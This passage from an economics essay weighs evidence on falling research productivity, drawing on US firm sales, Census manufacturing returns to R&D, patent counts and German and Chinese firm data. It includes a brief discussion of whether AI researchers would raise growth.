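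Other explanations concern how companies and regulators work. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s experimented on patients in ways that would now be unacceptable, and regulators have since demanded more evidence. An approval today comes with more knowledge about the drug's safety and benefits, which a count of approvals leaves out. Bloom and colleagues also mention work by Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu suggesting that companies increasingly repeat research that others have already found to be a dead end, which would be duplication and so affect λ rather than β.

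### Why approvals recovered

Scannell attributes the recovery since 2010 largely to genetics. Many rare diseases have a simple genetic cause, so researchers can identify the right patients and build laboratory models that predict human results fairly well. Common diseases usually involve many genes, and genetic methods have helped much less with them.

Half of the 46 drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, which the FDA defines as those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. The other 23 are no more than the total number approved in a typical year before 2010, although some of those earlier drugs were for rare diseases too. The average new drug now has fewer eligible patients, so approvals probably recovered more than the health benefits of drug research did.

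Drugs vary too much in their benefits for a count of approvals to settle this. Daraxonrasib, approved in 2026, doubled median survival for pancreatic cancer patients whose earlier treatment had failed, yet it counts the same as a cream for hand eczema approved the year before. The drug center's total also leaves out vaccines, including those for COVID-19, because another part of the FDA approves them.

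## US firms: sales, employment, market value and productivity

When Bloom and colleagues measured output by the sales of listed American companies, research productivity fell by about 11% a year, faster than for any chip, crop or disease they studied. β was only about 1 because sales grew so quickly. They studied companies because computer chips and corn may not represent the wider economy. Company data also help address the objection that a growing economy adds product lines, so research effort and research productivity within each firm could have stayed constant while more and more firms worked on chips or corn.

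### How a firm's growth can reflect its ideas

Companies rarely publish a measure of how good their products or methods are, so Bloom and colleagues instead used growth in sales, stock market value, employment, and sales per worker. They cite evidence that a company's market value rises on news that it has received a patent, and that companies with more patents later grow faster in sales and employment.

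In simple economic models, a good idea makes a firm larger without raising its sales per worker. A company that finds a cheaper way to make its product can cut its price, win customers and hire more people. Workers move between firms until pay is equal everywhere, and because pay in these models is proportional to sales per worker, sales per worker becomes equal too. Bloom and colleagues included the measure because it does reflect productivity if firms also need some fixed staff, regardless of how much they produce.

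A firm's sales can grow much faster than its productivity, so a β of about 1 for firms can be consistent with a β of about 3 for the US economy. In a hypothetical market where customers buy 4% more for every 1% cut in price, a company that becomes 1% more productive and cuts its price by 1% earns about 3% more revenue. A β of 1.1 for sales would then correspond to 3.3 for productivity, close to the estimate for the US economy.

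Firms also grow for reasons unrelated to research, such as buying a competitor, and a good idea does not always lead to growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* argues that researchers still produce valuable innovations at historical rates, but that barriers to commercialization keep innovative firms from gaining market share. If so, sales understate how many ideas researchers have recently produced, and measured research productivity would fall even if ideas were no harder to find.

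### Listed firms since 1980

Bloom and colleagues started with 15,128 companies in the Compustat database that had reported research spending since 1980. They averaged each company's growth over the 1980s, the 1990s, 2000–2007 and 2010–2015, leaving out 2008 and 2009 because of the financial crisis. A decade counted only if the company had at least three years of growth figures and its average growth was positive. To be included, a company needed at least two consecutive decades that counted.

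When output is measured by sales, the sample includes 1,712 firms followed over two decades, but only 469 over three and 149 over four. Companies that stay listed that long are mostly large and established. Klenow and Li find that large established firms contribute only a tenth of US growth, although they employ a quarter of workers.

Across all four output measures and three lengths of time, research productivity fell by 4.2% to 14.5% a year. The paper gives β only for firms followed over three decades. In the table, output growth is the productivity decline divided by β, and the last column is effort growth divided by output growth.

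| Output measure | Firms | Effort growth, per year | Productivity decline, per year | Output growth, per year | β from productivity decline | β from effort growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 469 | 6.7% | 11.1% | about 10% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Market value | 335 | 5.6% | 9.2% | about 10% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Employment | 319 | 6.9% | 14.5% | about 8% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Sales per worker | 337 | 2.4% | 4.5% | about 4% | 1.1 | 0.6 |

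To keep its sales growing at a constant rate for a decade, the average firm would need three times as much research effort at the end as at the beginning. For sales per worker, it would need 1.6 times as much. The choice of deflator hardly matters here because output grew so fast. In the 2019 appendix, Bloom and colleagues find that β for sales falls only from 1.1 to 1.0 with either alternative deflator. Setting λ to three quarters lowers β to about 0.9.

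Changes in research productivity varied widely across firms. Research productivity, measured by sales, rose in 22% of firms followed over two decades, 12% of those followed over three and 15% of those followed over four. Bloom and colleagues write that it fell in more than 85% of their sample. That is true of the longer samples but not of the two-decade sample, which is by far the largest. Research productivity stayed roughly constant, changing by less than 1% a year, in at most 5% of firms in each group.

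### Maturing firms and added products

Much of the decline comes from slower growth rather than more research. For the 469 firms in the sales row, effort grew by 6.7% a year. The other 4.4 percentage points of the decline come from sales growth, which fell about 2.4-fold over the period. Companies often join the stock market while they are young and growing fast, then slow down as they mature, as a shop chain would once it had opened in every large town. This may be why β is so much lower when calculated from the growth of effort, a method that ignores the slowdown.

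Even the rest of the decline does not clearly show that ideas became harder to find, because a company can add products as it grows. Suppose a company with 10 products and 100 researchers adds one product a year, growing by 10%. Later it has 100 products and 1,000 researchers, adds ten products a year, and still grows by 10%. The number of new products per researcher is unchanged. But growth divided by research effort has fallen 10-fold while the company has become 10 times as large, so β is 1.

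Bloom and colleagues mention a growth model by Tor Jakob Klette and Samuel Kortum in which firms have varying numbers of products, but their own calculation treats each firm as a single line of research. The β values from effort growth are all below 1, so added products could explain them without any diminishing returns. Sales per worker has a similar problem, because adding products does not by itself raise it, but the researchers working on those products still count as effort. The company data are therefore weaker evidence than the figures for chips, where the product stayed the same.

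### Leaving out firms that shrank

Bloom and colleagues drop decades of negative growth because innovating does not make a firm shrink, and because negative research productivity has no meaning in their framework. But this rule biases measured growth upwards, which makes β too low. It keeps firms that grew through good luck and removes those that shrank through bad luck or because they lost customers to a rival's better product. Measured sales growth is about 10% a year after inflation, several times the growth rate of the US economy.

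They tested the rule, and several other choices, on the firms followed over three decades:

| Version, with output measured by sales | Firms | Effort growth, per year | Productivity decline, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 469 | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Growth below 1% raised to 1% | 986 | 4.1% | 10.3% |
| The same, with as many of the highest growth rates lowered | 986 | 4.1% | 8.9% |
| Median yearly growth in place of the mean | 586 | 6.6% | 9.2% |
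| Only firms with rising research effort | 356 | 8.1% | 12.3% |
| No firms with any decade of negative growth | 367 | 8.6% | 14.4% |

Adding back the firms that shrank doubles the sample but barely changes the productivity decline. It would change β more, though the paper doesn't report output growth for the larger sample. If growth were 5% a year instead of 10%, a productivity decline of 10.3% would give a β of about 2.

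The 1% minimum is also arbitrary. A firm whose sales growth went from 10% to −2% counts as having fallen to 1%, a 10-fold drop in growth, but with a minimum of 0.5% the drop would be 20-fold. These checks are good evidence that research productivity fell in the sample as a whole, but not of how fast it fell. A further check weights firms equally instead of by research effort, and its result matches the main estimate in every digit. An exact match is very unlikely, so it may be an error.

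### The check with Census data

For the 2020 article, Bloom and colleagues repeated the analysis with confidential data from the US Census Bureau. They used firms that reported manufacturing sales in the censuses of 1982, 1992, 2002 and 2012 and had some research spending in each decade. This gave about 1,300 firms and 2,700 observations, only about two per firm.

The Census data cover private companies and the American subsidiaries of foreign ones, most of which Compustat misses. They exclude American companies' operations abroad. Companies are legally required to answer the surveys and have less reason to make their figures look good than when they report to shareholders. The Census Bureau also checks large firms' answers against their tax returns. According to *The Rising Returns to R&D*, the 2020 article found declines of 8% to 10% a year for firms, so using Census data does not seem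 to have changed the result much.

### Rising returns in manufacturing

*The Rising Returns to R&D*, by Yoshiki Ando, James Bessen and Xiupeng Wang, uses a much larger sample of Census data, with more than 670,000 yearly observations of individual factories. It reaches the opposite conclusion, that ideas are not getting harder to find.

Like the agricultural economists, Ando and colleagues treat research as adding to a stock of knowledge, K, which loses a fraction, δ, of its value each year:

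K(next year) = research spending + (1 − δ) × K(this year)

They then estimate how a factory's TFP varies with its owner's stock:

ln TFP = ε × ln K + controls for the industry and the year

Here ε is the elasticity, the percentage by which TFP is higher when K is 1% larger. Most of the estimates use the previous year's research spending in place of K, which gives nearly the same ε as long as research grows steadily.

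The elasticity of factory productivity with respect to company research spending was 0.010 in 1977–1991 and in the 1990s, 0.013 in 2000–2007 and 0.019 in 2008–2018. This means that if a company spent twice as much on research as another in its industry, its factories were about 0.7% more productive in 1977–1991 and 1.3% more productive in 2008–2018. The elasticity was roughly twice as high for each industry's largest firm as for other firms, and close to zero for firms with fewer than 100 employees.

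Successful companies can afford more research, which might produce this pattern even if research had no effect. To rule this out, Ando and colleagues used only the part of research spending that they could predict from changes in tax credits, and found the same rise. When they compared each factory with itself over time, the elasticities were lower but still rose, from 0.001 in the first period to 0.010 in the last. Among Compustat firms that reported in both 1976 and 2018, the elasticity also rose, from 0.070 to 0.089, after controlling for firm and year. The use of Census data instead of company accounts therefore doesn't fully explain the disagreement with Bloom and colleagues.

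The marginal return is the extra yearly output from one more dollar of research capital:

marginal return = ε × output / K

If δ is 15%, the usual assumption, the return was 8.8% in the first period, 5.8% in the 1990s, 21.6% in 2000–2007 and 23.5% in 2008–2018. It at least doubled over the whole period for every value of δ from 10% to 30%. Most of the rise was a jump between the 1990s and the 2000s. Less than half of that jump came from the higher elasticity, and the rest came from a rise in the typical firm's output per dollar of research capital.

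Ando and colleagues also ask why companies kept raising their research budgets if each researcher was achieving so much less. As with crops, one answer is that a 1% improvement is worth more to a larger business, which can therefore pay more for it.

Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, can fall even with a higher elasticity. If K keeps growing at the same rate, doubling ε doubles the TFP growth that comes from research. But research effort that grows by 4% a year rises 3.3-fold in 30 years, so growth per researcher would still fall by about 40%.

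### Faster obsolescence

To explain the higher returns, Ando and colleagues start from what research capital costs a company. A company should keep investing until the return on the last dollar just covers the cost of holding it for a year:

marginal return = price of research × (r + δ)

The interest rate, r, is what the company could have earned elsewhere, and δ is the value lost as its products go out of date. If the return has doubled, a term on the right side of the equation should have risen. Yet the wages of scientists and engineers fell by about 5% relative to other wages between 1988 and 2018, and tax treatment became more generous. The real interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell from 6.9% in 1982 to 1.2% in 2018. Ando and colleagues also find no sign that research became harder to expand quickly, or that employers gained more power to hold down researchers' pay. This leaves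 faster obsolescence as the explanation, provided they have considered every alternative.

Ando and colleagues therefore looked for direct evidence of rivalry between firms. *The Intangible Divide*, an earlier study published by the U.S. Census Bureau in 2025, found that firms invest less in innovation when their rivals invest more. In manufacturing, this effect was more than twice as strong in 2008–2018 as in 1977–1991. Ando and colleagues infer that at least 12% of research capital became obsolete each year in 1977–1991, and at least 32% in 2008–2018. The increase is only about twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain.

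Patent data offer some support for the mechanism. In *Obsolete Firms*, Ma uses patents and citations to measure how obsolete each company's technology is, and finds that greater obsolescence predicts much slower growth and lower productivity, especially in competitive markets.

Ando and colleagues suggest that returns may have been stable once obsolescence is subtracted, but their own figures do not fit this well. They compare returns calculated with the same δ in every period, but if δ rose from 12% to 32%, each period needs its own value. Interpolating between their results and extending them slightly gives a return of about 7.5% in the first period and 51% in the last. Obsolescence explains fewer than 20 points of that increase of more than 40. The first-period return would also be below δ, meaning that research lost money, so the levels are probably unreliable.

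### Private gains without national growth

Faster obsolescence can raise private returns without productivity growth. If the companies in an industry add 12 units of useful knowledge a year and 12% of their stock becomes obsolete each year, the stock settles at 100 units. If the obsolescence rate rises to 30%, the companies need to add 30 units a year to maintain that stock. Research effort rises 2.5-fold and productivity does not grow, although each researcher adds as much as before. With an interest rate of 5% and a constant price of research, the return that companies require rises from 17% to 35%.

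Part of a company's gain may also be a rival's loss. A product that is only 2% better can take most of a competitor's customers, so the company's sales might double while its customers gain only 2%. Ando and colleagues compare firms within the same industry and year, so their elasticity reflects how far research puts one firm ahead of another, not how fast the whole industry advances. For the same reason, converting it into a β would be a mistake. Taking 1/ε, as for farm research, would give a β of more than 50.

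The obsolescence argument is incomplete, however, because the economy keeps the improvement when a better product replaces an old one, even though the old product's maker loses its investment. If products were replaced 2.6 times as often (the ratio of 32% to 12%) and each replacement was as large an improvement as before, productivity should have grown 2.6 times as fast. It did not, so the average improvement must have become smaller. Research effort also rose, so research productivity fell, as Bloom and colleagues define it.

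Ando and Bessen argue in a related paper that rising obsolescence can slow growth for a time even if research productivity has not declined. In that case, growth should recover once obsolescence stops rising, and a β calculated from past data would overstate how much research future growth will need. This explanation may have limited scope, because Klenow and Li find that most growth comes from firms improving their own products rather than replacing those of others.

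### A weaker link between research and productivity

Lashkari and Pearce (2026) find in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* that the elasticity fell. Over the period they study, manufacturing TFP growth dropped from about 1.3% a year in 1987–2007 to almost zero in 2010–2022, while research spending rose relative to both output and employment. Growth slowed among both large and small firms, and both in fast-growing industries and in others.

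They average productivity, Z, and research spending, R, over four-year periods and estimate

ln Z(next period) = ε × ln R + ρ × ln Z(this period) + a constant for each industry or firm

where ρ measures how far productivity persists from one period to the next. An ordinary regression of this kind is biased in short data series, so they use a standard correction, system GMM, which relies on earlier values of research and productivity.

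At the industry level, ε is a third to a half lower for 1987–2022 than for 1987–2006 in every version. The full period includes the earlier one, so the effect of research since 2007 must have been much weaker still. If the full-period figure were a simple average, the later elasticity would be close to zero. Lashkari and Pearce did not estimate it separately, because three four-year periods gave implausible results.

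Among individual Compustat firms, the evidence is less clear. In one estimate using labor productivity, ε falls from 0.103 to 0.066 between the two periods. But when Lashkari and Pearce control for changes that affected all firms at the same time, ε is near zero in both periods and the difference between them is smaller.

The two studies differ in several ways that affect the comparison:

| | Ando and colleagues | Lashkari and Pearce |
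|---|---|---|
| Period | 1976–2018 | 1987–2022 |
| Companies | Listed and private manufacturers | Listed manufacturers |
| Productivity measured for | Factories | Whole industries, and firms |
| Comparison | Firms in the same industry and year | Industries or firms over time |
| Research deflator | Price index for research | Wages of male graduates |

The deflator matters least because it is the same for every firm in a given year, so controlling for the year removes nearly all of its effect. Whether the elasticity is measured for firms or for whole industries probably matters most. Lashkari and Pearce's industry figures include both the knowledge firms gain from one another's research and the sales they take from one another, so gains at a rival's expense largely cancel out. This would explain why the elasticity rose in comparisons between firms but fell for whole industries. Lashkari and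 Pearce themselves note that faster obsolescence, or less learning from other firms' research, could reconcile the results.

Their estimates cannot show why research became less effective. Companies may have moved to harder problems, or to goals that productivity statistics miss. The most productive firms in each industry did not slow down as a group, which fits poorly with a general shortage of ideas, although these firms were too small to affect the total much. But Lashkari and Pearce choose these firms partly by their current productivity, which favors companies that have just improved.

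The industry-level result is more relevant for estimating how many researchers an industry needs. A company can overtake its rivals by doubling its research, but if they all double their research, the gains they make at one another's expense cancel out.

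## Patents per researcher

A firm's sales depend on many things besides its research, so some economists count patents instead. A patent gives an inventor temporary exclusive rights to an invention that examiners judge to be new, useful and not obvious. A decline in patents per researcher inspired some of the first growth models with diminishing returns. In the most complete recent count, which covers US employers since 1977, patents per research dollar rose.

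### The decline before 1990

Evenson (1984), in *International Invention*, compared patents with the number of scientists and engineers in about 50 countries. Between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, the ratio fell in almost all of them. American inventors received 104 patents at home per 1,000 scientists and engineers in 1967 and 66 in 1980. In France, the figure fell from 356 to 124. In West Germany and Japan it peaked in 1971, but was still above its 1967 level in 1980.

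Evenson thought of each field as a pool of possible inventions, which inventors use up and basic research refills. By the early 1980s, most subclasses in the US patent system no longer received new patents. New fields were opening, but not fast enough to make up for the exhausted ones.

Part of the American decline came from the Patent Office's limited capacity to process applications. Griliches (1989), in *Patents*, showed that the number of patents granted followed the number of patent examiners more closely than the number of applications. In 1979, the Patent Office could not afford to print all the patents it had approved. Griliches called the fall in total grants during the 1970s a "bureaucratic mirage". The number of American scientists and engineers rose by only 16% between 1967 and 1980, so if grants to Americans had stayed level, Evenson's ratio would have fallen by 14% instead of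 37%.

Americans filed around 64,000 patent applications a year from the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s, while research spending grew. Griliches estimated that the number of applications from a given amount of research fell by 1% to 2% a year. Only a small part of this decline came from research shifting towards industries that patent less, such as computing. That shift lowered patents per dollar by about 3% between 1957 and 1976.

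Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, started from an even larger gap between research effort and results. US research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant, so patents per researcher had fallen by about 4.5% a year.

### Patents in the theory of diminishing returns

Kortum's model of random draws, described in the first section, explains this pattern. A new technique earns a patent only if it beats every earlier one. If researchers have made K draws so far for a product, the latest draw is the best with a probability of 1/K. With S draws a year,

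patents per year = S / K

When S grows at a steady rate, g_S, K eventually grows at the same rate. S is the yearly addition to K, so S / K then equals g_S. The number of patents a year stays constant while the number of researchers keeps growing, so patents per researcher fall by g_S a year.

In this model, each patent improves the product by an average of 1/β, measured in logarithms. Multiplying the number of patents by this average gives g_A = g_S / β, which is the steady-growth rule from the first section with λ = 1.

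The model assumes that the average patent always represents the same percentage improvement and that inventors always patent the same share of what they find. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) considers other explanations for the fall in patents per researcher, including that companies had stopped patenting some of their inventions. Kortum had earlier concluded that this must be part of the explanation, but left it out of the model because surveys of research managers did not support it.

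### US employers since 1977

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched patents to Census Bureau records of US private nonfarm employers from 1977 to 2021. They matched 92% of the records of US-based patent owners. They dated patents by application year and stopped at 2016 because many later applications were still pending.

"Ideas are getting harder to find" could mean four different things, and Fort and colleagues test each of them:

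| Possible meaning | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The average research dollar yields fewer patents | Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar | Up about 1.5-fold; down among listed companies |
| Extra research yields fewer extra patents | Elasticity of patents to research spending | Up from 0.26 to 0.48 |
| Firms get fewer patents whatever they spend | Average patents in each five-year period, after controlling for research | Clear decline in 2 of 18 versions |
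| Patents do less for growth | Link between growth in a firm's patents and in its sales per worker | Positive, and stronger at the end than at the start |

The 1.5-fold rise covers only companies in the official research surveys, and these companies received about 60% of the patents. Until 1992, the surveys went only to manufacturers known to do research, but afterwards they included many other firms. If the added firms patented more per dollar, the wider coverage would explain part of the rise.

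Among listed companies, patents per research dollar followed the same path for about a decade, then fell below their starting level. Fort and colleagues see this as a reason to look beyond these companies, whose share of US patents fell from 63% to 55%. Manufacturers' share fell more, from 78% in the late 1970s to 30% in the 2010s.

To estimate the elasticity, they compare each firm with itself over time:

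patents = exp(η × ln R + period effect + firm effect)

Here R is the firm's stock of past research, which loses 15% of its value each year, and η is the elasticity. A firm that doubled its research stock would get about 20% more patents at the first period's elasticity of 0.26, and about 40% more at 0.48. (The appendix table gives 0.51 for the last period.) Many patenting firms never appear in the research surveys, so Fort and colleagues also tried three payroll measures in place of research spending. The elasticity of patents rose whichever measure they used, for example from 0.46 to 0.62 with total payroll.

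To measure the link between patents and growth, they compare five-year changes in firms' patent stocks and sales per worker. In 1977–82, when one firm's patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster than another's, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17, the difference in sales-per-worker growth was 3.7 points.

A similar regression for total sales, which also controls for employment, splits the growth of patenting firms into the parts predicted by patents, by employment, and by neither. Patents predicted between 1 and 4 points of growth in every five-year period, and 19 of the 70 points over the full 40 years. The part predicted by neither was 8 points in 2002–07, but −3 in 2007–12 and −1 in 2012–17. On these figures, something other than firms' own patents reduced growth.

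### What comparisons within a firm can miss

The rising elasticity is weak evidence about β, the effect of the whole economy's accumulated knowledge. That knowledge is the same for every firm in a given year, so the period effects absorb it. The elasticity is closer to a firm-level version of λ, and it could rise even while research was getting harder for everyone.

Any effect of β should therefore appear in the period effects, but these are hard to interpret. A period effect gives the patents predicted for a firm with exactly one unit of research stock. When the elasticity rises, the fitted line gets steeper and its level at one unit tends to drop, by an amount that depends on the unit. With research spending as the input, the period effect for patents falls by 3.3 in natural logarithms between the first and last periods. Using a unit a thousand times larger, such as millions of dollars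 instead of thousands, would halve that fall.

The number of the 18 versions that decline is therefore weak evidence in either direction. (Fort and colleagues describe 15 of the others as flat, rising or mixed, which leaves one unaccounted for.) The study's best evidence on whether research has become harder is its simplest measure, patents per research dollar. Unlike the regressions, however, this measure does not adjust for changes in patenting that affect all firms.

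### Is a patent a constant measure?

Patents per dollar can rise because companies patent more of what they invent. Griliches cites the economist Jacob Schmookler, who argued that American companies patented less after the late 1930s partly because courts had become hostile to corporate patents. Griliches thought this might have reversed by the late 1980s. If so, companies gained a reason to patent more during the years Fort and colleagues study. Their 1.5-fold rise would disappear if patents per invention had grown by 1.2% a year.

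Measures of patent quality partly address this objection. Fort and colleagues count how often other companies' patents cite a patent within five years. These citations per research dollar rose steadily until the last decade, then flattened. But the number of patents also grew, and more patents produce more citations, so this measure could rise without any gain in quality.

Another measure counts breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged with the personal computer and the internet, then collapsed, but still ended above their starting level. Software, telecommunications and other information firms produced 7% of breakthroughs in the late 1970s and 37% in the 2010s.

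This pattern looks like one of Evenson's pools filling and then draining. Fort and colleagues note that the later decline agrees with Bloom and colleagues' studies of individual fields. New fields can keep the national number of breakthroughs up while research on chips or corn gets harder.

Asterisk reports, however, that in the 2025 version of the study, the average patent added less to its owner's stock market value than in the past. Asterisk takes this as a sign that markets reward good technology less, but the decline would also occur if companies were patenting smaller improvements.

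Fort and colleagues adjust research spending for consumer prices rather than wages. This choice understates the rise in patents per researcher, so it cannot explain the rise. If real research wages rose by 0.8% a year, as Growiec and colleagues found, patents per effective researcher roughly doubled.

The older decline is more sensitive to the choice of price index. Griliches calculated that most or all of it would vanish if the cost of research had risen 3% to 4% a year faster than the official index showed. But that cost might have risen because each discovery took more equipment and more people, in which case adjusting for it would remove the diminishing returns that economists were trying to measure.

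Patents also miss ideas that companies keep secret or cannot protect. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that these ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting scarcer. They are somewhat reassured by the steady link between patents and growth, but that link covers only the growth that patents predict. The contribution of unpatented ideas falls mostly into the rest of growth, which shrank.

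### From effort to ideas, and from ideas to growth

The estimates of Bloom and colleagues combine two links, which patents make it possible to separate:

growth / effort = (patents / effort) × (growth / patents)

In Fort and colleagues' data, growth in sales per worker was roughly flat while research spending rose 2.9-fold, so growth per research dollar fell about 2.9-fold. Patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold, so growth per patent must have fallen more than 4-fold.

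This is compatible with their finding that patents still raise growth as much as ever, because the regression relates a firm's growth to the percentage by which its patent stock grows. Ten new patents enlarge a stock of 100 by 10%, but a stock of 1,000 by only 1%. If the link is constant in percentage terms, each patent therefore adds less growth as patents accumulate.

The same distinction applied to transistors. If each patent adds a fixed amount to the level of technology, the idea production function with λ = 1 gives

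patents per researcher = α × A^(1−β)

The number of new ideas per unit of research effort rises with the stock of ideas, A, whenever β is below 1, even though percentage growth is getting harder to achieve. A 1.5-fold rise in patents per dollar over 35 years is therefore compatible with falling research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, if the stock of ideas grew by more than about 1.2% a year.

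If every patent is instead worth a fixed percentage improvement, as in Kortum's model, the two findings do conflict. Growth from research should then have risen more than 4-fold, in line with the number of patents. In Fort and colleagues' regression, the growth predicted from patents rose only from 8 points in the first 20 years to 11 points in the last 20. If research spending grew steadily, it was about 1.8 times as high in the second half as in the first. Even the growth linked to patents therefore fell by about a quarter per research dollar, or by about an eighth after adjusting for research wages. These figures are rough because the predictions are rounded to whole points.

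Fort and colleagues discuss this gap. They say that more research predicts more patents a year but does not guarantee faster percentage growth in the patent stock. They also suggest that firms may now gain less from one another's ideas, which would lower all firms' growth without affecting the link between a firm's own patents and its sales.

A weak link between ideas and growth cannot explain every field. Asterisk gives the example that crop yields could stagnate despite successful breeding if farmers did not buy the better seeds, but American wheat farmers have been replacing their varieties faster than they used to. For computer chips, progress is measured by the number of transistors on a chip that a company already sells, which leaves little room for problems with markets or adoption. The 18-fold fall in research productivity there must come mainly from the research itself, or from research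 aimed at other goals.

The split matters most for the national figures and for firms' sales, which depend on competition, regulation and how quickly technology spreads. Asterisk cites work by Ryan Decker and others, who find that the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, but less productive firms have gained market share. The β of about 3 for the US economy would include any such effect.

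### Would more AI researchers raise growth?

*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the US policy organization Economic Innovation Group, applies the split to AI. (Goldschlag, a co-author of the patent study, works there.) The essay starts from a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that powerful AI will amount to "a country of geniuses". If falling research productivity were the main constraint on growth, adding millions of AI researchers would be the right remedy. But if firms find ideas as easily as before, and growth is weak for other reasons, the new ideas will face the same obstacles.

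The essay suggests several obstacles, without claiming to know how much each matters:

- **Slower diffusion.** Ideas may spread less quickly from leading firms to the rest, which would also fit with rising market concentration and fewer new firms.
- **Demographic change.** The labor force has grown more slowly since the 1970s, which has reduced the rate at which people start companies.
- **Political influence.** Market leaders are more likely to have political connections and less likely to innovate. Federal regulation alone does not seem to explain the decline in new and fast-growing firms.

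The best reply comes from the patent study itself, in which Fort and colleagues find that firms with faster-growing patent stocks still grow faster, and that this link is at least as strong as in the 1970s. Other factors have lowered growth for all firms, but new ideas still add to it. More ideas should therefore help even if those factors remain.

Patents predicted about half a percentage point of sales growth a year, so doubling the growth of every firm's patent stock would add roughly another half a point. This estimate may be too low, because the regression holds employment constant and leaves out what other firms learn from a patent. It may also be too high, because a firm takes some of its extra sales from rivals.

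The obstacles also bias forecasts in two opposite directions. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year, with 1 percentage point from research and 1 from other sources. Later, research effort has tripled and contributes 1.5 points, while other sources contribute 0.5. Research productivity has halved, but a calculation based on total growth, which is still 2%, shows it falling to a third. The calculated β is therefore too high and overstates how quickly research will get harder. But the same calculation also overstates the effect of adding researchers. It gives 4% growth if research effort doubles, when growth would rise to only 3.5% because the 0.5 points from other sources would not double.

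AI could also work on the obstacles directly. Economic Innovation Group accepts that AI may raise growth by making goods and services cheaper to provide, and may help address the other drags. A reader of the essay pointed out that AI systems can pass on everything they have learned by copying their parameters, which takes seconds. That would speed up the spread of knowledge between systems with the same owner, but a leading firm would have no more reason than it has today to share what it knows with a competitor.

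## Germany, China and Japan

Almost all the estimates so far come from American data, and the United States may be a poor guide to other countries. It has led the world in technology since the Second World War and grew exceptionally fast in the decades that followed. A country that has grown unusually fast tends to slow towards the average, whether or not research has become harder. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, therefore repeated Bloom and colleagues' company study for China and Germany, the biggest spenders on research in Asia and the European Union.

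The test is only partly independent, because German and Chinese companies draw on much of the same science as American ones. It can still show whether the decline has a purely American cause, such as US regulation.

### German and Chinese firms

The German data come from a voluntary yearly innovation survey that ran from 1992 to 2017. Most of the firms are small and private, and the median firm has 31 employees. The Chinese data cover companies listed on the domestic stock market between 2001 and 2019, with a median of 1,775 employees. Boeing and Hünermund kept the US sample rules, which overstate growth by dropping decades in which a firm shrank. They divided research spending by the wages of highly skilled employees in Germany and of science workers in China. For each firm, they compared research productivity in one decade with the next, then averaged the changes, giving more weight to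 firms with more researchers.

| Country | Output measure | Firms | Effort growth, per year | Productivity decline, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Sales | 1,121 | 3.8% | 7.8% |
| Germany | Employment | 1,317 | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| Germany | Sales per worker | 966 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Germany | Sales of new products | 230 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| China | Sales | 516 | 21.4% | 27.3% |
| China | Employment | 332 | 24.0% | 15.4% |
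| China | Sales per worker | 480 | 21.0% | 23.1% |
| China | Market value | 601 | 21.2% | 29.3% |

The average decline is 5.2% a year in Germany and 23.8% in China. The paper's text gives the German range as 3.7% to 7.8%, but the 5.2% average is correct only if it includes the 2.4% figure for sales per worker. To keep firms growing at a constant rate for a decade, research effort would have to rise 1.7-fold at the German rate and about 11-fold at the Chinese rate.

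Boeing and Hünermund compare German firms with the whole US economy when they describe the German decline as very close to the American one. The declines for US listed companies were larger on every measure the two studies share, including sales, where the US decline was 11.1% a year. The US companies were mostly bigger, and the US study followed them for three decades instead of two, so differences between the samples may explain some of the gap.

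About half of the decline in German research productivity measured by sales, and more than half of the decline measured by employment, comes from slower growth rather than more research. Measured by sales of new products, which are closest to what researchers produce, research productivity fell by less than effort grew, so growth in these sales must have sped up. This is a reason to doubt that the other German figures reflect only research getting harder, although 230 firms is a small sample.

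Research productivity also rose at many German firms. Boeing and Hünermund infer that large companies with big research budgets account for most of the average decline.

### Why China's decline was so steep

Boeing and Hünermund warn against projecting the Chinese rate forward. They found that research productivity fell by only 7.3% a year between 2010–2014 and 2015–2019. At that rate, effort would have to double over a decade instead of rising 11-fold. If the slower rate applied from 2010 onwards, research productivity must have fallen by more than a third every year in the late 2000s to produce the average for the whole period. Ideas are unlikely to run out that quickly, so most of the early decline probably has another cause.

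One possible explanation is the end of catch-up growth. A company far behind the leaders can grow quickly by adapting existing technology, which takes little research, but as it catches up it has to invent more. The OECD's *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*, an essay on the same results, suggests that the slower recent decline may reflect this transition, since China now works near the research frontier in many fields. If this explanation is right, the steep fall would not happen again.

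Another possible cause of the decline is state direction of research. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *More R&D, less growth?*, attribute the decline partly to policies that pursue technological self-sufficiency and national security instead of growth. *Innovative China* adds that policy distortions have weakened the gains that normally come from new firms entering and resources moving to better firms. But Boeing and Hünermund describe Chinese policy as increasingly inward-looking. If that were the main cause, the decline should have sped up in the 2010s, but it slowed. State direction is more convincing as a warning about the future, which is how ZEW, Boeing's institute, uses it in its press release *Decline in Research Productivity Harms Economic Growth*.

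South Korea is a rough comparison because it was also completing a long catch-up. According to Asia Business Daily's *Bank of Korea*, a news report on a central bank study, companies' productivity growth fell from 6.1% a year in 2001–2010 to 0.5% in 2011–2020, even though Korea ranked second in the world for research spending. If research effort did not shrink, research productivity fell at least 12-fold, or about 25% a year. A decline as steep as China's is therefore possible without China's policies.

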